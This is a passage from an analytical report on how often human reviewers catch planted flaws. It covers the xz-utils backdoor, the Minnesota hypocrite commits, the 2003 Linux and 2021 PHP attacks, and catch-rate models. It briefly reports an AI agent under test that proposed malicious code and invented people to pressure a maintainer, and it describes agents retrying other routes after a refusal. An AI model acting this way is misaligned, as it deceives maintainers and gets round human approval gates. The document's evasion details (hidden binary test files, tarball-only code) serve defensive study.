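The 39 commits include the encryption patch, which was valid but had to be removed because of its false name. That leaves 38 commits with uncorrected errors. Adding the 25 corrected earlier and the one its author asked to remove gives 64 incorrect commits. The total is 413 after excluding the encryption patch, the irrelevant commits and those older than the group. About 15% of the good-faith changes that maintainers had approved were therefore wrong.

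This figure leaves out the flawed patches that maintainers rejected, so it isn't a miss rate. "Incorrect" includes fixes that were incomplete or did not work, as well as those that created a security problem. The figure still shows that faulty patches were not unusual, so a saboteur whose flaw was discovered could plausibly have called it a mistake.

The researchers had not noticed these errors. In an open letter quoted on LWN, they wrote that, as far as they could tell, the 190 patches then up for removal had all been correct when they submitted them.

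The re-review also gives a rough idea of how many approved errors stay hidden. Before it began, other developers had corrected 25 of these commits, and the errors in another 38 had gone unnoticed. Ordinary use and maintenance had exposed at most about 40% of the errors (25 of 63). If the same share of approved use-after-free bugs had been exposed, the baseline catch rate would fall from 56.6% to about 34%. This is only an illustration, since many of the university's errors were probably harmless enough to escape notice, and most of its patches had been in the kernel for less than three years.

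The re-review also began with a false alarm, when Kroah-Hartman mistook clumsy patches for malicious ones. He had good reason to suspect the group, which had recently deceived his colleagues. The re-review found 38 real errors, but most of the work went into confirming changes that were already sound.

### Testing people without asking them

Critics objected mainly that the maintainers had not consented. Wheeler cited the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules for research on people, which requires informed consent. Another commenter on LWN, one of four researchers who had complained to the conference, argued that wasted time is a harm even if nobody is injured, and that deliberate deception makes the harm worse.

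The maintainers lost more than the time it took to read a few lines of code. Mason and colleagues say the reviewer of the RapidIO patch was trying to teach someone he took for a beginner, while the sender knew the patch was bad. They found it "especially hurtful" that an educational institution had abused this kind of help. The false names also broke the kernel's rules, which require contributors to use a known identity when they certify that they have the right to submit their code.

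Wu and Lu replied that they were studying the review process and not individuals, that they had collected no personal information, and that they had kept the patches short to save maintainers' time. They hadn't consulted the university's ethics board beforehand because they didn't think of the test as research on people. The board agreed with them when they asked after the objections. The distinction between studying the process and studying people is difficult to accept, since the process consisted of people reading emails. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer on the Technical Advisory Board, bluntly rejected it on LWN. By 24 April 2021, Lu had apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021) for not consulting the community or obtaining its permission.

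One LWN commenter who didn't think the offence was serious considered comparisons with medical experiments absurd, and pointed out that his employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who would click. Another replied that somebody senior at a company authorises such tests, and that employees accept monitoring in their terms of employment. No one with authority over the kernel had agreed to the test.

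Consent is difficult in this kind of research because asking each maintainer would forewarn them, and the experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that forewarned reviewers catch more flaws than usual. But Wu and Lu could have asked the project's leaders, who could have approved the test without telling individual reviewers when to expect it. Wu and Lu recommend involving community leaders in this way in their withdrawal letter. The leaders could also have made sure that no faulty patch reached the kernel, so that Wu and Lu could safely run a much larger test and let reviewers finish their work on each patch. If the test had included sound patches, it could also have measured false alarms.

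## The xz-utils backdoor and other real planted code

The Minnesota researchers were strangers to the Linux maintainers who received their faulty patches, but the person who put a backdoor into xz-utils in February 2024 had worked on the software for more than two years and was one of its two maintainers.

xz-utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Many other programs use its library, liblzma. On some versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins is one of them. The backdoor would have let an attacker run any command on such a computer without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer who came across it by accident, warned the public on 29 March 2024. By then it had mostly reached only test versions of these systems.

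### How a stranger became a maintainer

The attacker used the name "Jia Tan". According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021, which added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed that seem harmless even in hindsight. Lasse Collin, who maintained the software, began merging them in February 2022.

Jia Tan presumably sent these patches to earn trust, but there was nothing wrong with them, so even a perfect reviewer who judged each change on its own would have approved them.

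In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained that patches to xz "spend years on this mailing list". Lasse Collin, the maintainer, had already merged four from Jia Tan, the account that later planted the backdoor. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz, and over the following weeks he and Kumar pressed Collin to hand over the project. Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that the community wanted more. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

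Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data. Collin could have looked them up, but new names are common on mailing lists, and their complaint that he was slow to reply was true. If he had refused help from everyone he couldn't trace, he would probably have lost honest contributors too.

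By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan was merging changes directly. Jia Tan also began receiving the project's bug reports, including those from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, and later took over making releases. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service they controlled.

Jia Tan nearly gained the same trust in the Linux kernel project when Collin proposed, on 20 March 2024, that the two of them maintain the kernel's xz code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm. But the position could have been very useful to an attacker because kernel maintainers don't review a trusted colleague's collected changes again, as Kroah-Hartman had explained to Wu in 2020.

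### A maintainer who kept checking

Collin checked Jia Tan's work and caught some mistakes. In review notes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind xz, he goes through Jia Tan's changes from December 2022 to March 2024. He had fixed a memory leak in one, reversed another that he disliked, and spotted an error that had been in place from January to November 2023. Most of the changes were sound, and the mistakes he had corrected looked like ones any programmer might make.

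However, Collin eventually accepted some additions to the library that he considered useless but technically harmless, after Jia Tan kept insisting on them. These additions had nothing to do with the backdoor, but the same persistence might also get a harmful change past a reluctant reviewer.

Collin's feedback once helped the attacker. His comment on a compression setting in early 2024 gave Jia Tan what Collin calls "a good excuse" to update part of the hidden code. Reviewers normally take an author's response to a comment as a good sign.

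Collin also writes that he never reviewed anything in the project's GitHub settings folder. He doesn't report any sabotage there, but his review couldn't have caught any.

### Code that no diff displayed

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the repository (the project's public store of code and its history), hidden inside test files. Compression software needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles them correctly. Because these files contain binary data rather than readable text, a reviewer can learn little more from a diff than that a file has changed.

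A note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, said that people had made many of the files by hand and that there was no better source for them than the files themselves. Cox concludes that Jia Tan took advantage of this to add files that nobody would review carefully.

One possible clue was that version 5.6.0 didn't use the new files for any tests, as Freund (2024) points out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. But Collin explains that the test script tries every file in the folder that matches a pattern, so a contributor could add a test just by adding a file. A reviewer who knew this would have had little reason to wonder why no test mentioned the new files by name.

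Asking how Jia Tan had made the files would have been more useful. Jia Tan replaced them on 9 March, writing in the accompanying message that the originals contained random data from Jia Tan's own machine and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. This sounds like good practice, but a sceptical reviewer could have asked for the program that generated the files, run it and compared its output with the files. In his notes, Collin now anticipates replacement files that come with such a program.

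The hidden files did nothing by themselves. The code that activated them was in the release archive, or tarball, a bundle of files that a project publishes for each new version. Linux distributions such as Debian, which assemble complete systems, often build their software from these archives. Freund reported that the activating code was "solely in the distributed tarballs", and Tukaani (2024) confirms that it was never in the public repository.

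A reviewer could therefore have read every line of every diff in the repository without finding this part of the attack. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's sensitivity to it was zero because the diffs contained no evidence of it. More time, training or suspicion would have helped only if it had led the reviewer to open the archive.

A release archive normally contains files that the repository lacks. Tools generate some of them while a maintainer prepares the release, so that other people can build the software without those tools. The altered file had the name of a standard file that belonged in the archive, so its presence was not suspicious even though its contents were wrong.

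The archive's contents were public. Freund's report links to the altered line in Debian's public copy, and Debian added version 5.6.0 to its development system two days after its release. Anyone preparing the Debian package could have compared the file with the standard version, but this would have meant checking generated files from a reputable project, in one of the many packages a distribution handles.

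Collin had once made a similar comparison. Before the release of version 5.4.5, he noticed that the archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had used the wrong command, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit it. Collin compared the archive with one he had made, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The evidence supports his decision, since his later check found nothing malicious in that archive.

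The same comparison would probably have exposed the altered file in 5.6.0 if Collin had used the same versions of the tools. He would only have had to ask for an explanation of each difference, without recognising the code as harmful. That can still take work, because archives also differ for innocent reasons. For example, the PDF manuals in xz releases contain their creation time.

### Half a second

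Freund found the backdoor while investigating slow logins, not while reviewing xz. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins on his Debian systems used a lot of processing power and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems in liblzma. In the test he published, a failed login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He traced the delay to liblzma and at first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the same code in the project's own releases.

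He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as accidental and credits him with averting a large-scale security catastrophe.

Other people had seen a symptom earlier, when Valgrind errors began to appear on systems related to Red Hat on 4 March. Four days later, Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The real fix came on 9 March, in the replacement test files. The errors were a good reason to investigate, but the people who saw them were relying on the attacker for an explanation.

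Freund had advantages that no reviewer of the original change had. He had a slow login to investigate, and he could compare the program's behaviour with and without the backdoor to see where it began to differ. His task was closer to the Pvote exercise, in which reviewers knew which part of the code contained a bug, than to reading an ordinary diff. Freund said that he was not a security researcher, so his success owed more to investigating something odd than to expertise in malicious code.

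A less clumsy backdoor might not have slowed anything down. The attack could also have failed without anyone discovering it. The login program loaded liblzma through another Linux component, and on 5 March that component's developers accepted a change that removed the connection. They wanted to reduce their software's dependencies, but the change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

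### Visible changes that still passed

Two other changes connected with Jia Tan were ordinary text that a reviewer could read in a diff.

On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan used a stray full stop to disable a protective sandbox in the xz program. The build process checks whether the operating system supports this kind of sandbox. The full stop made that check fail every time, so the software was always built without the sandbox. Cox's timeline and Collin's notes place the error in different files. Collin's account is probably more reliable, because he went through the code itself.

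The full stop was as small as the missing equals sign in the free-delivery example, and it caused no visible failure because the build behaved as it would on a system without that kind of sandbox. A test that required the sandbox on a system known to support it would have exposed the problem without anyone having to spot the character.

The project's history lists Collin as the committer of this change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, though Jia Tan might have forged his name. Collin later reported no sign of forgery, which makes a miss more likely. By 31 March, two days after Freund's public warning, he had found the sabotage in the same line, this time knowing that its author was hostile. This fits the experiments with forewarned reviewers, although a single case can't show how much the warning helped.

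The other change was to libarchive, a separate library for reading and writing archive files. In 2021, an account called JiaT75 replaced a function for printing text with one that programmers had long known to be less secure. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes a report by the technology site Ars Technica that "No one noticed at the time". The change looked suspicious only after the xz backdoor was discovered more than two years later.

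To catch the libarchive flaw, a reviewer had to know the difference between the two functions or look it up. Many of Braz and colleagues' participants lacked similar knowledge about MD5. In the Chromium OS records, by contrast, reviewers caught all 53 known uses of dangerous functions. The libarchive flaw may not match that category exactly, but it shows that reviewers can miss even a type of flaw that is usually easy to catch.

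We don't know that the libarchive change was sabotage. Programmers also choose weaker functions by mistake, and the change looks more suspicious now that people know what the same account did later. For measuring review, the intent matters less than the fact that a visible loss of security got through.

### Linux in 2003 and PHP in 2021

Attackers have also put code into well-known projects without going through a reviewer. In November 2003, someone added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel. The developers kept their main code in a system called BitKeeper, and BitMover, the company that made BitKeeper, maintained a copy for people who preferred another system, CVS. The intruder changed only the CVS copy and used the name of a trusted developer.

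An automatic comparison found the change. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003), the head of BitMover, explained that his company checked the public copy against its own every night. He said it took less than 24 hours to identify and correct the problem. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* says McVoy noticed that the change had no pointer to a record of approval. McVoy also mentions the missing pointer in his messages, but he says the nightly check flagged the file.

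McVoy corrected the file before he understood the attack. His first message called the problem annoying but "not a big deal". When a reader asked out of curiosity what the lines were, he posted them, and about 25 minutes later another reader said they looked like a backdoor. The lines appeared to check whether a user was the administrator, but because a character was missing, they could make the user the administrator instead. McVoy admitted he had missed this.

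Those 25 minutes are weak evidence about ordinary code review, because the readers knew that someone had probably broken in, they had only two lines to examine, and many people were on the list. McVoy had the same two lines and the same suspicion but did not see what the code did. The nightly comparison did not depend on how well the attacker had disguised the code, because it checked only for differences.

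The kernel developers disagreed somewhat about how dangerous the change had been. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said it could not have reached an official release because the people who merged changes did not use the CVS copy. McVoy worried that someone who did use it might have included the two lines in a later patch. The lines would then have gone through the ordinary review before a commit, possibly among many legitimate changes.

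The attack on PHP, a programming language for websites, was much less subtle. On 28 March 2021, someone used the names of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and one of its main developers, Nikita Popov, to add a backdoor to the language's code. According to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021), the attacker labelled the changes as typo fixes but did little to disguise the code itself.

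DevStyleR, a technology news site, reports that the developer Michael Voříšek first pointed out the anomaly. Popov told reporters that the developers noticed the first change during a routine review of code that had already been added, and WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports the same. According to the times in PHP.Watch's account, Popov reversed the change about five hours and 18 minutes after the attacker added it.

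Popov at first assumed that someone had taken over Lerdorf's account, so he blocked it. About seven hours after Popov had reversed the first change, the attacker restored the backdoor under Popov's name. Another developer, Levi Morrison, removed it after about an hour and 40 minutes. The developers later found that the attacker had used passwords to reach the server by a route Popov had not known about.

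No PHP release contained the backdoor. The attacker had put it in a version that the project planned to release at the end of the year, which left months for someone to find it.

| Planted or suspected change | Who or what noticed it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| xz backdoor, 2024 | Freund, after slow logins and memory errors | 33 days from the first affected release |
| xz sandbox check, 2024 | Collin, rereading the code after the warning | About a month |
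| libarchive function, 2021 | People looking back after the xz discovery | More than two years |
| Linux kernel copy, 2003 | Nightly automatic comparison | Less than 24 hours, according to McVoy |
| PHP, first change, 2021 | Developers reading newly added code | 5 hours 18 minutes to removal |
| PHP, second change, 2021 | Developers, already on alert | 1 hour 40 minutes to removal |

Detection was fastest for PHP, where the code was obvious to anyone who read it. The 2003 attempt was much harder to understand, but the developers had a trustworthy copy to compare it with. The changes linked to Jia Tan went undetected longest. They came through an apparently legitimate contributor, so checking whether the project had approved them would not have exposed them.

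The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an attack that needed a human's approval. An AI agent the institute was testing proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, after a warning from a student outside the project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student had begun to doubt himself under the agent's pressure before he tested the code safely and confirmed that it was malicious.

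### Cases that nobody reports

These cases show how planted code can get past people, but not how often it does. Nobody knows how many real attacks there were to find, whereas the organiser of Hack-a-Vote knew how many flaws had been planted. Catalogues such as the one containing CNCF's *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server* can list only attacks that somebody discovered and recognised.

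Suppose attackers try to plant 30 flaws in different projects. Reviewers stop 20 of them, but mistake 18 of those for honest errors and don't report them. People later discover four of the ten that got through. The public record would then contain six attacks, two of which reviewers had stopped, so reviewers would appear to catch 33% of attacks when they actually catch 67%.

The apparent rate can also be too high if many of the attacks that got through are still hidden, the same problem as in the Chromium OS records. Without knowing how many attacks are missing from each group, we can't correct the rate or even tell whether it is too high or too low.

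The times in the table have a similar problem. An attack that takes ten years to discover is missing from the record until then, so the average time to discovery among known cases is probably too short. The xz backdoor might never have been discovered if distributions had removed the link to liblzma before Freund noticed his slow logins.

Hindsight can also make warning signs seem clearer than they were. After the discovery, people looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes. Collin gives several ordinary explanations for the odd entries, and says one suspected change carried his name by agreement because he had done much of the work. Another change drew speculation because it shortened the project's instructions for reporting security problems, but Collin had already asked Jia Tan to simplify similar pages and thought this edit was reasonable too.

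Anyone who flagged every odd time zone, new test file or impatient email would have raised many false alarms. Accounts of a single attack don't show how often each sign appears in honest projects, so they aren't enough to judge whether that sign is useful.

### Release archives and trust since the attack

Some projects almost immediately changed how they obtained the xz code. Arch Linux began building version 5.6.1 from the repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku switched to copies of the repository two days later. Building from the repository would have defeated the xz backdoor, because the code that activated it was only in the release archive.

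An attacker with Jia Tan's access could respond by putting the activating part in the repository as well, but then anyone reading the diffs could see it. How much that helps depends on how well people read them, and the sandbox typo shows that even an experienced maintainer can miss sabotage that is visible in the diff.

The xz project published clean releases on 29 May 2024. Collin writes in his notes that archives after version 5.6.1 no longer include ready-made documentation for programmers, partly to reduce the number of generated files. Having fewer of these files should make it easier to compare an archive with the repository. The project also removed a feature that, according to Cox, had given the backdoor a place to attach. Collin notes that some of the work on that feature had been genuine.

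PHP moved its code to GitHub and began requiring contributors to use two-factor authentication. This makes a stolen password less useful, but it would not have stopped Jia Tan, whose account Collin had deliberately given access.

Changing how a small project decides whom to trust is harder. Collin took back sole control of the xz website and stopped forwarding the project's email to Jia Tan. This removed the attacker but left Collin with more of the work again. In January 2025 he opened an account for donations. Money might give a maintainer more time for reviews or make it easier to refuse an eager volunteer, but it can't show whether that volunteer is honest.

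The Linux kernel's May 2026 rule allows only a person with a known identity to vouch for a change as its reviewer. This should make invented supporters such as Kumar and Ens less useful, but it offers less protection against someone like Jia Tan, whose name Collin had known for more than two years. Maintainers still have to decide what makes an identity "known", and Jia Tan could provide a long record of good patches as evidence.

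## An estimate of how much a human gate catches

A reviewer stops a planted flaw only if five things happen in turn. The flaw must be visible in the material that reaches the reviewer. The reviewer must then read the item, look at the part that contains the flaw, recognise that something is wrong, and act by withholding approval. The catch rate is the product of the five probabilities:

catch rate = P(visible) × P(read) × P(looked at) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

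Each probability counts only the cases in which every earlier step succeeded. P(recognised), for example, is the share of flaws that reviewers recognise among those they have looked at. With illustrative values, the result is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 18%

No study has measured all five steps at one gate, so these inputs are guesses to illustrate the arithmetic. Only one input is below 0.7, yet this reviewer misses more than 80% of planted flaws. Even if training made recognition perfect, the reviewer would catch only 45%, because many flaws would be in material the reviewer never sees.

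### Evidence for each step

The code that activated the xz backdoor did not appear in any diff, so P(visible) was zero for anyone who reviewed only the repository. P(visible) can also be close to zero for approval prompts from AI agents. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description of a request scored 57% on questions about what was happening, compared with 82% for those who saw its consequence stated explicitly.

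At the company in He et al., 32% of pull requests had no human review by April 2026, so P(read) there would be at most 0.68. Even the order of the files can affect whether a reviewer looks at the right part. Recognizing a flaw takes knowledge that some reviewers lacked, such as those who judged MD5 to be safe.

The value of 0.9 for acting may be too high. Charoenwet and colleagues found that developers tried to fix only about 40% of the security concerns that reviewers raised. With 0.4 in place of 0.9, the example's catch rate falls from 18% to 8%. A gate should catch more if the reviewer's objection blocks the change than if the author may ignore it.

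Biro's experiment with AI-drafted replies shows why it helps to separate the steps. According to the PcMED Project, 20 doctors each received 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edit, and that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately correct the errors. If those counts apply to each error, doctors missed each one 65% to 75% of the time. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the flawed drafts would then have gone out after a doctor had edited them but left the error in. Those doctors had evidently worked on the draft, so they either did not look at the flawed part or did not recognise the error, and a rule requiring them to open every message would not have helped.

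Using published catch rates in the formula can count the same misses twice. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 21% of reviewers found the missing quantity check. Every participant had agreed to review the change and had the flaw on screen, so the 21% already covers both looking at the flaw and recognising it. The estimate is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.21 × 0.9, or about 14%. Treating the 21% as recognition alone and also multiplying by 0.7 for looking would give about 10%.

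Multiplying averages from separate studies can also underestimate how much a team catches. Suppose half of a team's reviewers read every change and recognise 60% of the flaws in what they read, while the other half read 60% of changes and recognise 20%. The averages are 80% and 40%, which multiply to 32%, but the team actually catches 36%, because the people who read more also recognise more.

### Three settings

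The estimates in this table are judgements based on measured catch rates, not confidence intervals. They apply to flaws like those that researchers planted, and they have not been adjusted for an attacker's choice of flaw.

| Setting | Estimated catch rate | Measured catch rates | Where judgement fills a gap |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Forewarned expert, short item | 50% to 90% | Gertz's radiologists: 80% to 95%. Bishop and McDaid's professionals: 72%. Developers with a security request in the 2022 study by Braz and colleagues: 46% and 61% | Not all the developers were security experts, and many of the radiology errors contradicted nearby text |
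| Routine reviewer, ordinary change | 10% to 40% | Developers without a warning: 3% to 65%. Peer reviewers at medical journals: 24% to 33%. Linux maintainers: one flaw of three identified | No experiment made flaws as rare as they are in normal code review |
| Person clearing many approval requests | 5% to 30% | Claude Code users, according to Hyrax: 14% overall, 5% after 50 prompts. Biro's doctors: 25% to 35%. Short descriptions in the study by Hossain and colleagues: 45%. Yan's participants: 60% | Flawed or unwanted items were common in the last three studies, and sessions were short |

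The top of the first range is slightly below the best radiologist's result because a planted flaw may not contradict anything on the page. The bottom is well above 32%, the share of developers who found the quantity flaw after a warning, because most of the developers tested were not security specialists. An expert facing an unfamiliar flaw could easily do worse than 50%.

For routine review, neither the 65% result nor the 3% result seems typical. The first came from SQL injection, a textbook flaw, and the second from a single catch among 33 people. The estimate also allows for the low-prevalence effect, but the size of that allowance is a guess.

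The last row depends heavily on the result Hyrax reports, because it is the only one from people who answered dozens of real prompts. If that result is wrong, the estimate should probably be higher. In the study by Li and colleagues, people perceived 8.6% of attacks after a general notice. That figure supports a low estimate only loosely, because it isn't a catch rate.

An older survey lends some support to the middle row. Stefan Wagner's *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006) reports that software reviews and inspections found a median of 30% of defects and a mean of 34%, with individual results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. Wagner weighted every result equally because many of the original papers did not report their sample sizes. The survey covers ordinary quality control, so it provides little evidence about sabotage, but it suggests that catch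 rates around 30% are not unusual.

### How much an approval lowers the risk

Take a reviewer near the upper end of the routine range, who catches 30% of flawed items and objects to 5% of sound ones. If 1 item in 1,000 is flawed, a million items would divide as follows:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed item | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Sound item | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
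| Total | 50,250 | 949,750 | 1,000,000 |

About 1 in 1,360 approved items is flawed, compared with 1 in 1,000 items before review. Only about 1 objection in 170 concerns a real flaw.

When flaws are rare, a simple ratio gives nearly the same answer. Approval multiplies the chance of a flaw by (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate), here 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. An objection multiplies it by catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate, 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6, so an objection is much stronger evidence than an approval. A manager who sees more than 160 needless objections for every useful one may still conclude that the reviewer is wasting people's time, even though the reviewer is stopping 30% of the flaws.

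In many projects, when a reviewer needlessly objects to a sound change, the author answers the objection and the change goes in later. In that case, about 1 in 1,430 approved items would be flawed.

A reviewer who caught 90% of flaws with the same false-alarm rate would leave about 1 in 9,500 approved items flawed. At the other extreme, a person who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands and refuses 3% of safe ones would reduce the risk that an approved command is dangerous only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120. At that catch rate, an approval is hardly evidence that anyone has established that the command is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

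### A second reviewer

Many organisations ask a second person to approve risky items. If each reviewer catches 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss a flaw 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch 51%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they still catch only 30%.

Engineers met the same problem in systems that run two or more programs, written by separate teams for the same task, in the hope that the programs won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why such programs tend to fail together. Some inputs are hard for every team, so programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate. The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Let m be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw. Over all flaws,

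P(both miss) = (average of m)² + variance of m

The first term is the result for independent misses. The variance measures how much flaws differ in difficulty. It is never negative, so two similar reviewers do worse than they would if their misses were independent, unless every flaw is equally hard.

Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a catch rate of 55%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 5%. One reviewer catches 30% on average. Two reviewers miss 20% of the easy flaws and 90% of the hard ones, so together they catch 45%, compared with 51% if every flaw had a 30% catch rate. The first reviewer catches many of the easy flaws, so 68% of the remaining flaws are hard, and the second reviewer catches only 21% of those remaining flaws.

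The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average but on 70% of attempts at the hardest input. Two independently written programs would fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

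In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 of them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that systems taking the majority answer of three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average. A second reviewer can likewise be worth having without doubling the protection. Panko's spreadsheet groups fit this pattern. They caught 83% of errors, but would have been expected to catch 95% if their members' misses were independent.

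### Reviewers who work differently

Pairing people who find different things difficult should help more. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. For reviewers A and B with different methods, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance of the two

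The covariance is negative if A tends to catch what B misses. Suppose A catches 55% of one half of the flaws and 5% of the other half, while B does the opposite. Each still averages 30%, but together they catch 57%, more than they would if their catches were independent. Such a pair might be a security specialist and a maintainer who knows the file well, or one person who reads the diff and another who compares the release archive with the repository.

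*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, applies the theory to finding faults, which is closer to code review than writing programs is. But a negative covariance is hard to establish. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with seeded errors, which the 2001 review calls rather contrived, and a positive one in Knight and Leveson's data. One method can also be so much weaker overall that two reviewers using the better method would catch more than one reviewer using each.

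Using different reviewers doesn't help if they rely on the same faulty information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue with two checking procedures that used the same table of definitions, so they could never disagree about an object's status. Someone who thought the results seemed thin went back to the data, read the source's own documentation, and found the errors. Two clerks who check the refund email without opening the order record would fail together for the same reason.

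Automatic checks can share this weakness with the person who uses them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracked where an agent's files had come from. It detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate benchmark. When it was used to block actions automatically, one agent's rate of harmful actions fell from 43% to 5%. That is better than their human reviewers did with any display, though on a different set of tasks. But the monitor also supplied the facts for the fullest display, so that display would not show a violation the monitor had missed. Combining the monitor's and the reviewers' catch rates as if they were independent would therefore overstate the protection.

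The formulas also apply only if each reviewer works as hard as they would alone. One of the plain reviewers in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues left the password flaw to a separate security assessment they assumed would follow. If having a second approver makes the first one careless, the pair may catch no more than a single conscientious reviewer. Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer finishes would reduce that risk but lead to more needless objections. If either reviewer can block a change and their false alarms are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate for each becomes nearly 10% for the pair.

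### A flaw chosen to get through

Wagner cites a definition by Littlewood and colleagues in which a detection method's effectiveness is an average over possible faults, weighted by how likely each is to be present. A saboteur chooses which fault to plant, so those likelihoods no longer apply.

In the example with easy and hard flaws, one reviewer catches 30% of flaws on average, but only 5% of those planted by an attacker who always chooses hard ones. Adding a similar reviewer raises the average, which is the figure a manager sees, to 45%, but the catch rate against the attacker the gate is meant to stop rises only to about 10%.

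Attackers don't know exactly what reviewers will miss. Wu and Lu carefully chose where to plant flaws in the Linux kernel, but one of their four intended flaws turned out to be valid code. In the same example, an attacker who judged difficulty correctly three times out of four would face a catch rate of about 18%, still well below the average.

The attacker also needs a flaw that achieves something. Yan's participants refused the unrequested phone call only 12% of the time, but an attacker gains little from a call to an airport. They refused the public post about travel 79% of the time. People may examine the harmful options most closely. Where a harmful request can look as ordinary as the phone call, the gate protects much less than its average catch rate suggests.

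### Repeated attempts and the cost of being caught

Someone who can try again without penalty will eventually get past any gate that is less than perfect. Being caught matters to an attacker mainly if it ends the attempts, which requires the reviewer to see that the flaw was deliberate. If c is the catch rate and q is the share of catches that expose the attacker, the chance of eventual success is:

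(1 − c) ÷ (1 − c + c × q)

| Share of catches that expose the attacker | Success at a 30% catch rate | Success at an 80% catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| All | 70% | 20% |

The formula assumes that the attacker has unlimited time and that reviewers never become more suspicious, so it overestimates a clumsy attacker's chance of success. It does show that a high catch rate gives little lasting protection if everyone takes each caught flaw for an honest mistake. Honest contributors send faulty patches too, so a single bad patch is poor evidence of malice. A project that records each contributor's serious errors is more likely to notice a pattern, but it will also cast suspicion on some honest people.

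A stranger with a free email account loses almost nothing if exposed, while "Jia Tan" would have lost more than two years of work. Attackers with more to lose should attack less often, but they also have more reason to wait and to choose a flaw that reviewers are very unlikely to catch, so their attacks may be harder to stop.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, AI agents are built to look for another way after a user refuses a request. If a user refuses each unwanted request 60% of the time, as Yan's participants did, and an agent tries three separate ways to get the same result, the user will stop all three only about 22% of the time. People who have just refused a request would probably be more alert to the next one, so the true figure should be higher. A system could avoid the problem by applying one refusal to every route to the same result, if it could recognise those routes.

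### Measuring one's own gate

An organisation can replace much of this guesswork by planting flaws in its own review queue. Reviewers should agree to the programme but not know when a test will arrive. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted items, and an automatic block should keep them out of the finished program, the payment system or the customer's inbox even if everyone approves them. The organiser should tell the reviewer about the test as soon as the reviewer has made a decision.

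The organiser has to decide before the test what counts as a catch. It is useful to measure both how often reviewers identify the flaw and how often they stop the item. System logs can also show whether they opened the relevant file or record. If 40 reviewers in 100 never open the order record, the organisation should change the procedure before it pays for training. The test should also include sound items of similar length, to measure false alarms.

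The number of tests determines how much the result means. This table assumes that reviewers catch 30% of the planted flaws.

| Tests | Catches | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |
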